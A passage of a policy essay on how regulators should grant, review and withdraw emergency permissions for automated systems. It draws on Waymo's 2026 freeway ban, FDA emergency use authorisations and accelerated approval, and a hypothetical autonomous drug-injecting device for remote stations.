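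Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. According to the amended NHTSA filing, new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Bay Area riders had to wait until about the start of August, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

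On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, effective 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

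Waymo then paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the company can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV gave no timetable.

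Waymo pointed out that the US 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its crash record remains good evidence about ordinary driving. But construction workers on foot have little protection from a car travelling at speed in a lane they believe is closed. If the DMV had waited for the problem to appear in crash statistics, it would have been waiting for someone to be hit. Cars that run the same software also tend to misread the same scene in the same way, so "isolated" is a poor description of seven cars making the same mistake on one day and three more doing something similar in November.

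The DMV narrowed Waymo's permission without ending it. Waymo had done something similar earlier in the year. According to an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA, it had tightened weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy for another defect. Narrowing is usually better than a complete ban if the operator can reliably identify the conditions in which the fault occurs, but it would not help with a fault that could occur on any road.

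### Who should carry out the review

Developers have to take part because they know the system best and can usually act first. Waymo restricted its cars the day after the May incidents, while California's November order came five days after the second incident. A developer should therefore always be able to stop its system without asking anyone.

Restarting the system, however, should require the agreement of someone independent. Twice in 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed, and both times its cars later drove into construction zones again. The filing describes decisions by two of the company's own bodies, a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board. Their members may have been sincere, but a company loses money every day its system is idle, and a finding that the design was at fault could be used against it in court. Engineers are also likely to overlook mistakes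 in their own assumptions.

The authority that granted the permission has a milder version of the same problem, because an investigation might show that it should have refused. In American aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents separately from the FAA, which certifies aircraft, so it could criticise the assumptions the FAA had accepted about pilots of the 737 MAX. Manufacturers help the NTSB establish the facts but do not write its conclusions. Developers of AI systems could have the same role.

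The independent committee in the stations' consent plan already includes a station worker and a doctor with no stake in the device. It also needs an engineer who can read the logs and a specialist in how people use machines under stress. RECOVERY's committee is a good model of independence. Its members declared possible conflicts of interest, received no payment and had no say in which treatments the trial tested. Two statisticians each programmed and ran the analyses, then compared their results.

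That independence mattered in May 2020. A paper in *The Lancet*, based on a large hospital registry, had linked hydroxychloroquine to a 34% higher risk of death. The British medicines regulator wrote to RECOVERY's investigators that they should immediately stop recruiting to the hydroxychloroquine group. Sandercock and colleagues reviewed the trial's data, and after much discussion over a holiday weekend the regulator let recruitment continue. According to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, some of the *Lancet* paper's authors retracted it on 5 June because they could not complete an independent audit of its data. By then RECOVERY's data had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit, and its investigators announced the result the same day.

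However, the station committee should not copy RECOVERY's secrecy. RECOVERY's members refused to show the regulator their interim figures on deaths because a leak could have ended the trial before it produced a reliable answer, but the stations have no trial to protect. If the committee finds a fault that could affect the next patient, it should tell the authority the same day rather than rely on manufacturer reports like those the UN rules will require for cars.

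### What happens to people who rely on the system

When the FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorisation, hospital patients who had already started the drug could finish their course if their doctor found it necessary. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) also confirmed that the drug was still approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Lupus patients had already faced shortages because of demand for the drug as a COVID-19 treatment, so the emergency use had harmed them more than its withdrawal did.

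Even so, officials gave a confusing account of the revocation. The health secretary, Alex Azar, appeared to suggest that it opened the way to broader use, according to Citeline's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim*. Doctors could still look up the guidance and choose another treatment, but a withdrawal notice sent to a station has to tell untrained staff exactly what to do for the next patient.

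The authority also has to make sure that a withdrawal reaches the device. The device acts only when the station's satellite link has failed, and it can't receive an order to stop then. It should therefore check for a valid permit whenever the link is working, and keep the syringe locked if the last successful check is more than, say, 24 hours old. During a longer outage, staff would lose a working device and have to use the card. A longer limit would avoid that but leave a dangerous device in use for longer after the authority had withdrawn its permit.

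A short suspension would lead to few extra deaths because stations can use the printed card. In fair-weather outages, using the card instead of a working device leads to about 0.25 extra deaths a year, or about 0.01 in two weeks. If the device were wrong in every case, a two-week suspension would prevent about 0.05 deaths. The authority should therefore suspend the device before investigating if the chance of such a fault is above about 15%, the same break-even point as for limiting the device to a quarter of the stations. Without the card, each day of suspension would lead to more than three times as many extra deaths.

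This assumes that staff can still use the card well. After two years with the device, they might treat 70% of the patients who need the drug instead of 80%, and 35% of those who don't instead of 25%. A year without the device would then lead to about 0.43 extra deaths instead of 0.25. Staff would still use the card in storms, but each of the 20 stations would have little more than one storm outage a year, which is not enough practice, so the permit should require regular drills.

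The operator may also have given up other safeguards. If it cancelled a planned second satellite link because the device seemed good enough, withdrawing the device would leave patients worse off than if the authority had never permitted it. The operator could then argue that the device had become too important to remove, even if it was faulty. To prevent this, the authority should approve a withdrawal plan before first use and require the operator to keep the alternatives in that plan available.

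Some people will have made decisions that they can't easily reverse, such as a worker with a heart condition who may have accepted a winter posting because the device was there. If the device is suspended, the operator should tell her promptly and offer her the next transport out without loss of pay. If no transport can reach the site for months during winter, the operator should send a doctor or more equipment on the last transport before then, in case the device is suspended later, even if no one has found a fault yet.

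A company can also abandon a system that regulators still permit. Second Sight made a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reported that the company had stopped supporting the implant, leaving more than 350 users with technology they might be unable to repair. The station operator could lose its device the same way if the developer went bankrupt. Before granting permission, the authority should require the developer to deposit the software, the test records and enough money for a year's maintenance with a third party, so that someone else can keep the device running safely while the operator arranges a replacement.

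## Keeping emergency permission from becoming the normal route

An authority may have a good plan for withdrawing a permit and never use it. If a device works fairly well, nobody has an urgent reason to end its permit, while its maker and users keep finding reasons to extend it. Regulatory creep is the spread of an exceptional permission beyond what its drafters intended. It can take four forms, all of which have occurred in American medicine: the permission lasts longer than planned, covers more uses, rests on weaker evidence, or applies in situations that its drafters would not have called an emergency.

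### Permissions that outlast the emergency

Until 2013, the declaration justifying an American emergency use authorization (EUA) expired after a year unless the health secretary renewed it. Congress then removed that limit, as FDA's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act of 2013 (PAHPRA) Medical Countermeasure (MCM)* (2014) explains.

During COVID-19, the United States had two kinds of emergency declaration in force. The general public health emergency, which lets the health department make grants and sign contracts, lapses after 90 days unless the secretary extends it. According to FDA's *FAQs*, the secretary extended it every three months from January 2020 until it ended on 11 May 2023. The separate declarations that supported the emergency use authorizations (EUAs) had no expiry date.

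Two months before the general emergency ended, the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, reworded the finding behind those separate declarations to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one. The US health department's notice, *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023), explains that this avoided the need for a new finding once the actual emergency was over.

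The EUA declarations then continued for another three years. On 29 June 2026 Becerra's successor, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the circumstances no longer justified them. The department announced the decision the next day and gave 180 days' notice for devices and a year for drugs and biological products, Respiratory Therapy reported. Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026) lists 26 December 2026 as the end date for the device declarations, and FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists 29 June 2027 for the others. The oldest declaration, for COVID-19 tests, will have lasted nearly seven years.

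The declaration with an expiry date ended first, which suggests that a permission is easier to end when someone has to renew it. But this is only one comparison, and the secretary kept renewing the 90-day emergency for more than three years.

Some permissions from older emergencies also remain. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2025) still lists tests for H7N9 bird flu and the respiratory disease MERS under declarations from 2013, for Ebola from 2014 and for Zika from 2016. An emergency authorization for an injector of atropine, a nerve-agent antidote, stayed in effect after the FDA approved a version of the product in 2018. An old permission for a rarely used laboratory test probably does little harm, so duration alone is weak evidence of a problem. Duration matters more when people still use the product and nobody is finding out whether it works.

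The U.S. Code (2021) requires the health secretary to review each emergency authorisation periodically, including its progress towards normal approval. But it sets no date by which a lack of progress ends the authorisation. It also leaves these decisions to "agency discretion", which gives courts little room to intervene.

### More products and more patients

The number of emergency use authorizations (EUAs) rose from one in 2005, for an anthrax vaccine, to 22 for the 2009 swine flu pandemic and, by the Petrie-Flom Center's count, nearly 400 for COVID-19 by January 2021. Parasidis and colleagues put the total above 400 by 8 March. Much of this growth reflects the size of the pandemic and shortages of tests, masks and ventilators, so it doesn't prove officials had become careless.

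Accelerated approval is a better example of an exceptional route becoming an ordinary one. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from ICER, an American institute that assesses the value of drugs, describes how it works. The FDA approves a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. A shrinking tumour, for example, may predict longer life. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real.

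The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when AIDS patients were demanding faster access to drugs. It is no longer unusual in cancer medicine, where about a third of drugs have since been approved this way, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025). That may be reasonable, since waiting to learn whether a drug extends life can take years that patients do not have.

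Right-to-try laws, which bypass the FDA, raised fears of a much larger expansion, but patients have made little use of the federal law. The FDA's yearly summaries have each listed only a few drugs, while the agency normally allows more than a thousand expanded access requests a year. Manufacturers can still refuse to supply a drug, and many prefer to keep the FDA involved. But the idea has spread in state law, and in 2023 Montana extended its right-to-try law to patients who were not terminally ill.

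### Evidence that never arrives

Accelerated approval depends on manufacturers finishing their confirmatory trials. HCPLive reported that 54 of 100 such trials that were complete or due by September 2021 were late. Manufacturers completed 27 of the late trials, a median of one year after the deadline. Another 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reported that the companies faced few consequences.

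*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers a longer period, from 1992 to 2025. Manufacturers had verified the benefit for 60% of accelerated approvals, were still running trials for 26% and no longer had approval for the other 14%. About one in five approvals with a final outcome had ended in withdrawal. If the unfinished trials turned out the same way, another 5% or so of all accelerated approvals would be withdrawn. The share could be higher, because the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest. A drug with a verified benefit may still not extend life. Most cancer drugs approved this way could not show a survival benefit after five years, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*.

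In 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency used this power in March 2024, when it rejected two applications from Regeneron for a blood-cancer drug because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough. Enforcing the rule before approval is easier than withdrawing a drug later, but patients who might have benefited have to wait.

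It is too early to tell how much the reform has helped. For drugs with a verified benefit, the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months between 1992 and 2014 to 33.6 months between 2015 and 2025, but much of the later period came before the reform. Part of the fall may also appear only because slower trials are still running. A drug that received accelerated approval in 2023, for example, is included only if its trial finished quickly.

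Ordinary approvals can also come to rely on weak evidence. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of two decades of adult cancer drugs. Most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, and approvals based on trials without a comparison group were becoming more common. Regular approval doesn't automatically require a confirmatory trial. An authority that tightens its emergency route therefore has to watch whether applicants with weak evidence start using the ordinary one.

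### What counts as an emergency

Congress created the EUA with bioterrorism in mind, but the 2013 law allowed the health secretary to act on a potential public health emergency without first declaring an actual one. It also removed the word "specified" from the descriptions of the biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, so officials no longer had to identify the agent as precisely.

Later decisions moved further from the original purpose. In 2018 the FDA authorised freeze-dried plasma for soldiers bleeding from combat injuries, under a provision covering other immediate threats to the lives of American forces. HHS's *Amended Determination of a Significant Potential for a Public Health Emergency* (2024) expanded a finding about H7N9 bird flu to all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential. The 2013 declaration stayed in force on this broader basis.

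In August 2025 the health department opened the emergency route to animal drugs against New World screwworm, a parasite that infests livestock and was approaching the Mexican border. HHS (2025) acknowledged that the risk to human health in the United States "remains very low" but cited the threat to animals and the food supply. The FDA had approved no drug against the parasite, so this was a sensible use of the power. Each of these steps is defensible compared with the one before it. But a livestock parasite is very different from an anthrax attack, and officials who compare each request only with the last one may never notice how much their use of the power has expanded.

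### What has happened with AI and what people fear

The two conscious pilots who left Garmin's Autoland engaged over Colorado were using it beyond its stated purpose. One flight does not establish a trend, but it suggests that a capable person will sometimes leave an emergency system in charge because it is already working.

The larger danger is that an operator will use such a system to save money. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical stations asks the authority to let the device act whenever no doctor answers, even if the satellite link is working. If the authority agrees, the operator could stop employing doctors at night. Yet the request sounds humane, because a patient without a doctor is in the same danger whether the cause is a storm or a busy night.

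If a quarter of fair-weather emergencies with a working link happened at night, the device would replace the doctor in about 440 cases a year. The doctor saves about 5.5 more lives per 1,000 such patients than the device, so the change would lead to about 2.4 more deaths a year. That is nearly ten times the 0.25 lives a year that the device saves compared with the printed card in fair-weather outages. The device would be as accurate as before, and every log entry would correctly show that no doctor had answered.

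The same permit could become routine in other ways. The authority might renew it because staff had forgotten how to use the card, extend it to a second drug without a new trial, or accept the developer's own tests after an update because earlier updates had caused no problems. These examples are hypothetical, but each has a parallel in medicine.

### Why permissions spread

People reorganise their work around an available product, so ending its permission can hurt patients for a time. When the health department ended the COVID-19 declarations, it noted that reliance on emergency products had declined. Authorities can most easily end permissions that few people still need, so heavy use can keep a bad permission in force.

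Makers also have less reason to finish their research. A company whose product is already on sale may gain little if a trial succeeds and lose the whole market if it fails. Suppose a device earns $10 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of failing its trial. Each year of delay is worth about $2 million to the company on average, not counting what it saves by postponing the trial. Even without dishonesty, the trial can run late because the company assigns its best engineers to other work.

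Officials may also fear blame. If they withdraw a device, reporters can find the next patient who died without it, whereas deaths caused by a slightly inferior device are hard to distinguish from the many that would have happened anyway. Fear of blame can also make officials too cautious. In 1976 the US government vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode, called it a policymaking disaster but worried that officials would learn to respond too slowly next time. Fear of blame doesn't always stop officials from withdrawing permission. The FDA, for example, quickly revoked its authorisation for hydroxychloroquine.

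Applicants can also cite one permission to argue for another. If the authority accepted 400 shadow cases for the stations, an ambulance company with poor mobile coverage would ask why it needed more. A city clinic could then cite the ambulance company's permission. An authority can weaken this argument by publishing the reasons specific to the stations, such as the link failures and the lack of a nearby hospital. Later applicants would have to show that the same reasons applied to them.

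### How well the safeguards work

If an emergency permission expires automatically, someone has to decide to renew it. Renewal can become a formality, as 90-day extensions can, so the renewing authority should have to make the original findings again using current data. An expiry date also works well for the station device, which can store the date and lock itself even when no withdrawal order can reach it.

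Someone other than the beneficiary should decide whether the emergency exists. The United States divides the roles between the health secretary and the FDA, but this achieves that separation only partly, because the FDA belongs to the secretary's department. Politics can affect both the granting and the revoking of an authorisation. The FDA authorised plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients on the eve of the 2020 Republican convention. When it revoked the COVID-19 vaccines' emergency use authorisations in August 2025, Health Secretary Kennedy presented this as keeping a promise to end the emergency, according to RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025). The new approvals he announced were for people at higher risk.

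For the stations, a telecommunications regulator could decide each year whether the link failures were still unavoidable. It would understand such failures and have no stake in the device. But it could still make mistakes, and it couldn't judge the medical evidence, so it should be able to end the emergency permission but not grant it.

A cap on use catches gradual expansion, but it can also block treatment that a patient needs. The device is expected to act in about 16 fair-weather outages a year. If outages occurred independently, chance alone would produce more than 24 in about 2% of years. A device that locked itself after 24 uses would deny treatment to the 25th patient because earlier patients had used up the allowance. Reaching the cap should instead start an investigation, while the device keeps working in genuine outages.

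Missing a deadline for full approval needs to have a consequence, as the late drug trials show. An authority can copy the 2022 reform and require the developer to have the necessary study running before the first permitted use. It should also choose a study that the developer can finish by the deadline. Otherwise, the authority will have to extend the deadline, and the developer will expect another extension next time.

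Logging every activation is the easiest safeguard to add, and it helps enforce the others, since enforcing a cap requires counting activations. But the operator controls the satellite dish and could unplug it, so the log needs a second source, which the satellite company can provide by reporting directly which links were working and when. A log also can't show that a use is unjustified if the rules have been changed to permit it. In the night-rota example, the problem is the rota itself, which even an accurate log would not reveal.

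The authority therefore has to measure the human fallback as well as the device. It can record how many doctors are on duty, how quickly they answer and how often staff practise with the card. If the operator lets the fallback decline, a fine is better than immediate withdrawal, which would hurt the patients the doctors were meant to protect. Suppose the operator saves $500,000 a year by cutting the night rota. If inspectors catch such cuts half the time, a fine below $1 million would still leave the operator better off on average. Monthly staffing records would make detection almost certain, so a fine slightly above $500,000 would be enough. The authority should exempt shortages that the operator couldn't prevent, such as those caused by an epidemic among the doctors.

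### When wider permission is justified

Some expansion simply reflects learning. The FDA allowed several Zika tests onto the ordinary market after first authorising them for emergencies, which is how a temporary permission ought to end. Data collection under an EUA once had to stop when the authorisation ended, but one of the 2013 changes let it continue for a reasonable time afterwards.

Strict limits can also lead to deaths. Accelerated approval has brought drugs to patients about three years earlier than the traditional route, and several of the cancer drugs have significantly improved survival. If the FDA had waited for complete evidence on every drug, it would have kept out the ones that later failed, but some patients would have died waiting for the ones that worked. The large share of accelerated approvals with a verified benefit is a reason to keep the route open, although we can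 learn little from it about how large the benefits were or how much harm the failures did.

The station device is a good candidate for expansion because its permit excludes storms, when 24 of the 40 yearly outages happen. After a year in shadow mode, the developer would have about 196 storm cases. If an improved version were right in 180 of them (92%), its true accuracy would probably be at least 87%, well above the 78% it needs to beat the card. If it did as well in real storm outages, extending the permit would save about 0.38 more lives a year, compared with 0.25 for the original fair-weather use. Refusing the extension only because the original permit was limited to fair weather would deny patients that benefit.

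Patients in the night-rota request have no doctor for a different reason than those in the storm request. In a storm outage, nobody can reach a doctor, and the operator has new evidence about how the device performs. In the night-rota case, the operator has no such evidence and can itself cause the lack of a doctor that it wants the device to cover. An authority can therefore approve the storm request and refuse the night-rota request without being inconsistent.

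### Expiry and renewal terms for the remote stations

The following invented terms apply to the fair-weather permit. A storm permit would need its own evidence and end date.

| Term | Rule (invented example) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months, ending when transport can reach every station; the device stores the date | It locks without a message, and staff aren't stranded by the change |
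| Renewal | The permit ends unless the authority renews it; the operator applies three months earlier | Nobody can extend it by doing nothing |
| Evidence | Outcomes for every outage patient, including those treated with the card, and a year of shadow results | Missing outcomes could hide harm |
| Alternatives | The device must still beat the card and any new link or staffing that the operator could reasonably provide | A second link may make the device unnecessary |
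| Emergency | The telecommunications regulator confirms each year that the outages remain unavoidable | The operator doesn't judge its own excuse |
| Use | More than 24 activations in a year start an investigation within two weeks | Growth gets attention without locking out a patient |
| Records | The device logs each activation; the satellite company reports link failures separately | An unplugged dish shows up as a mismatch |
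| Human fallback | Doctor numbers and answering times stay at least as good as at the start; staff practise with the card every three months | The operator can't turn an emergency device into a staffing plan |
| Penalty | The operator pays twice what it saved by reducing cover, into the compensation fund | Cutting cover loses money even if some cuts go unnoticed |
| New uses | A new drug, new weather or a new definition of "no doctor" requires a separate application | One permission doesn't become evidence for another |
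| Final limit | Two renewals, then ordinary certification or the end of use | Temporary permission lasts at most 36 months |

The authority should state in the first permit what evidence ordinary certification will require, and the developer must be able to gather that evidence within 36 months. In that time the device would act in only about 48 fair-weather outages. Even if it never malfunctioned, those uses would show only that its malfunction rate was below about 6%. Reaching 300 real uses would take nearly 19 years, so requiring that many for certification would make the deadline meaningless.

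The developer could instead provide about 5,900 shadow cases, 300 staged outages in which the device injects a dummy, and a full review of all 48 real outages. The staged outages would test the needle, the lock and the staff, which shadow mode cannot do.

If the device still falls short after 36 months, the stations should return to the card. If the device really was as good as it seemed, returning to the card would lead to about one extra death every four years, on the invented figures. The authority has to be willing to accept that loss when it sets the deadline, because otherwise the developer can expect another extension.
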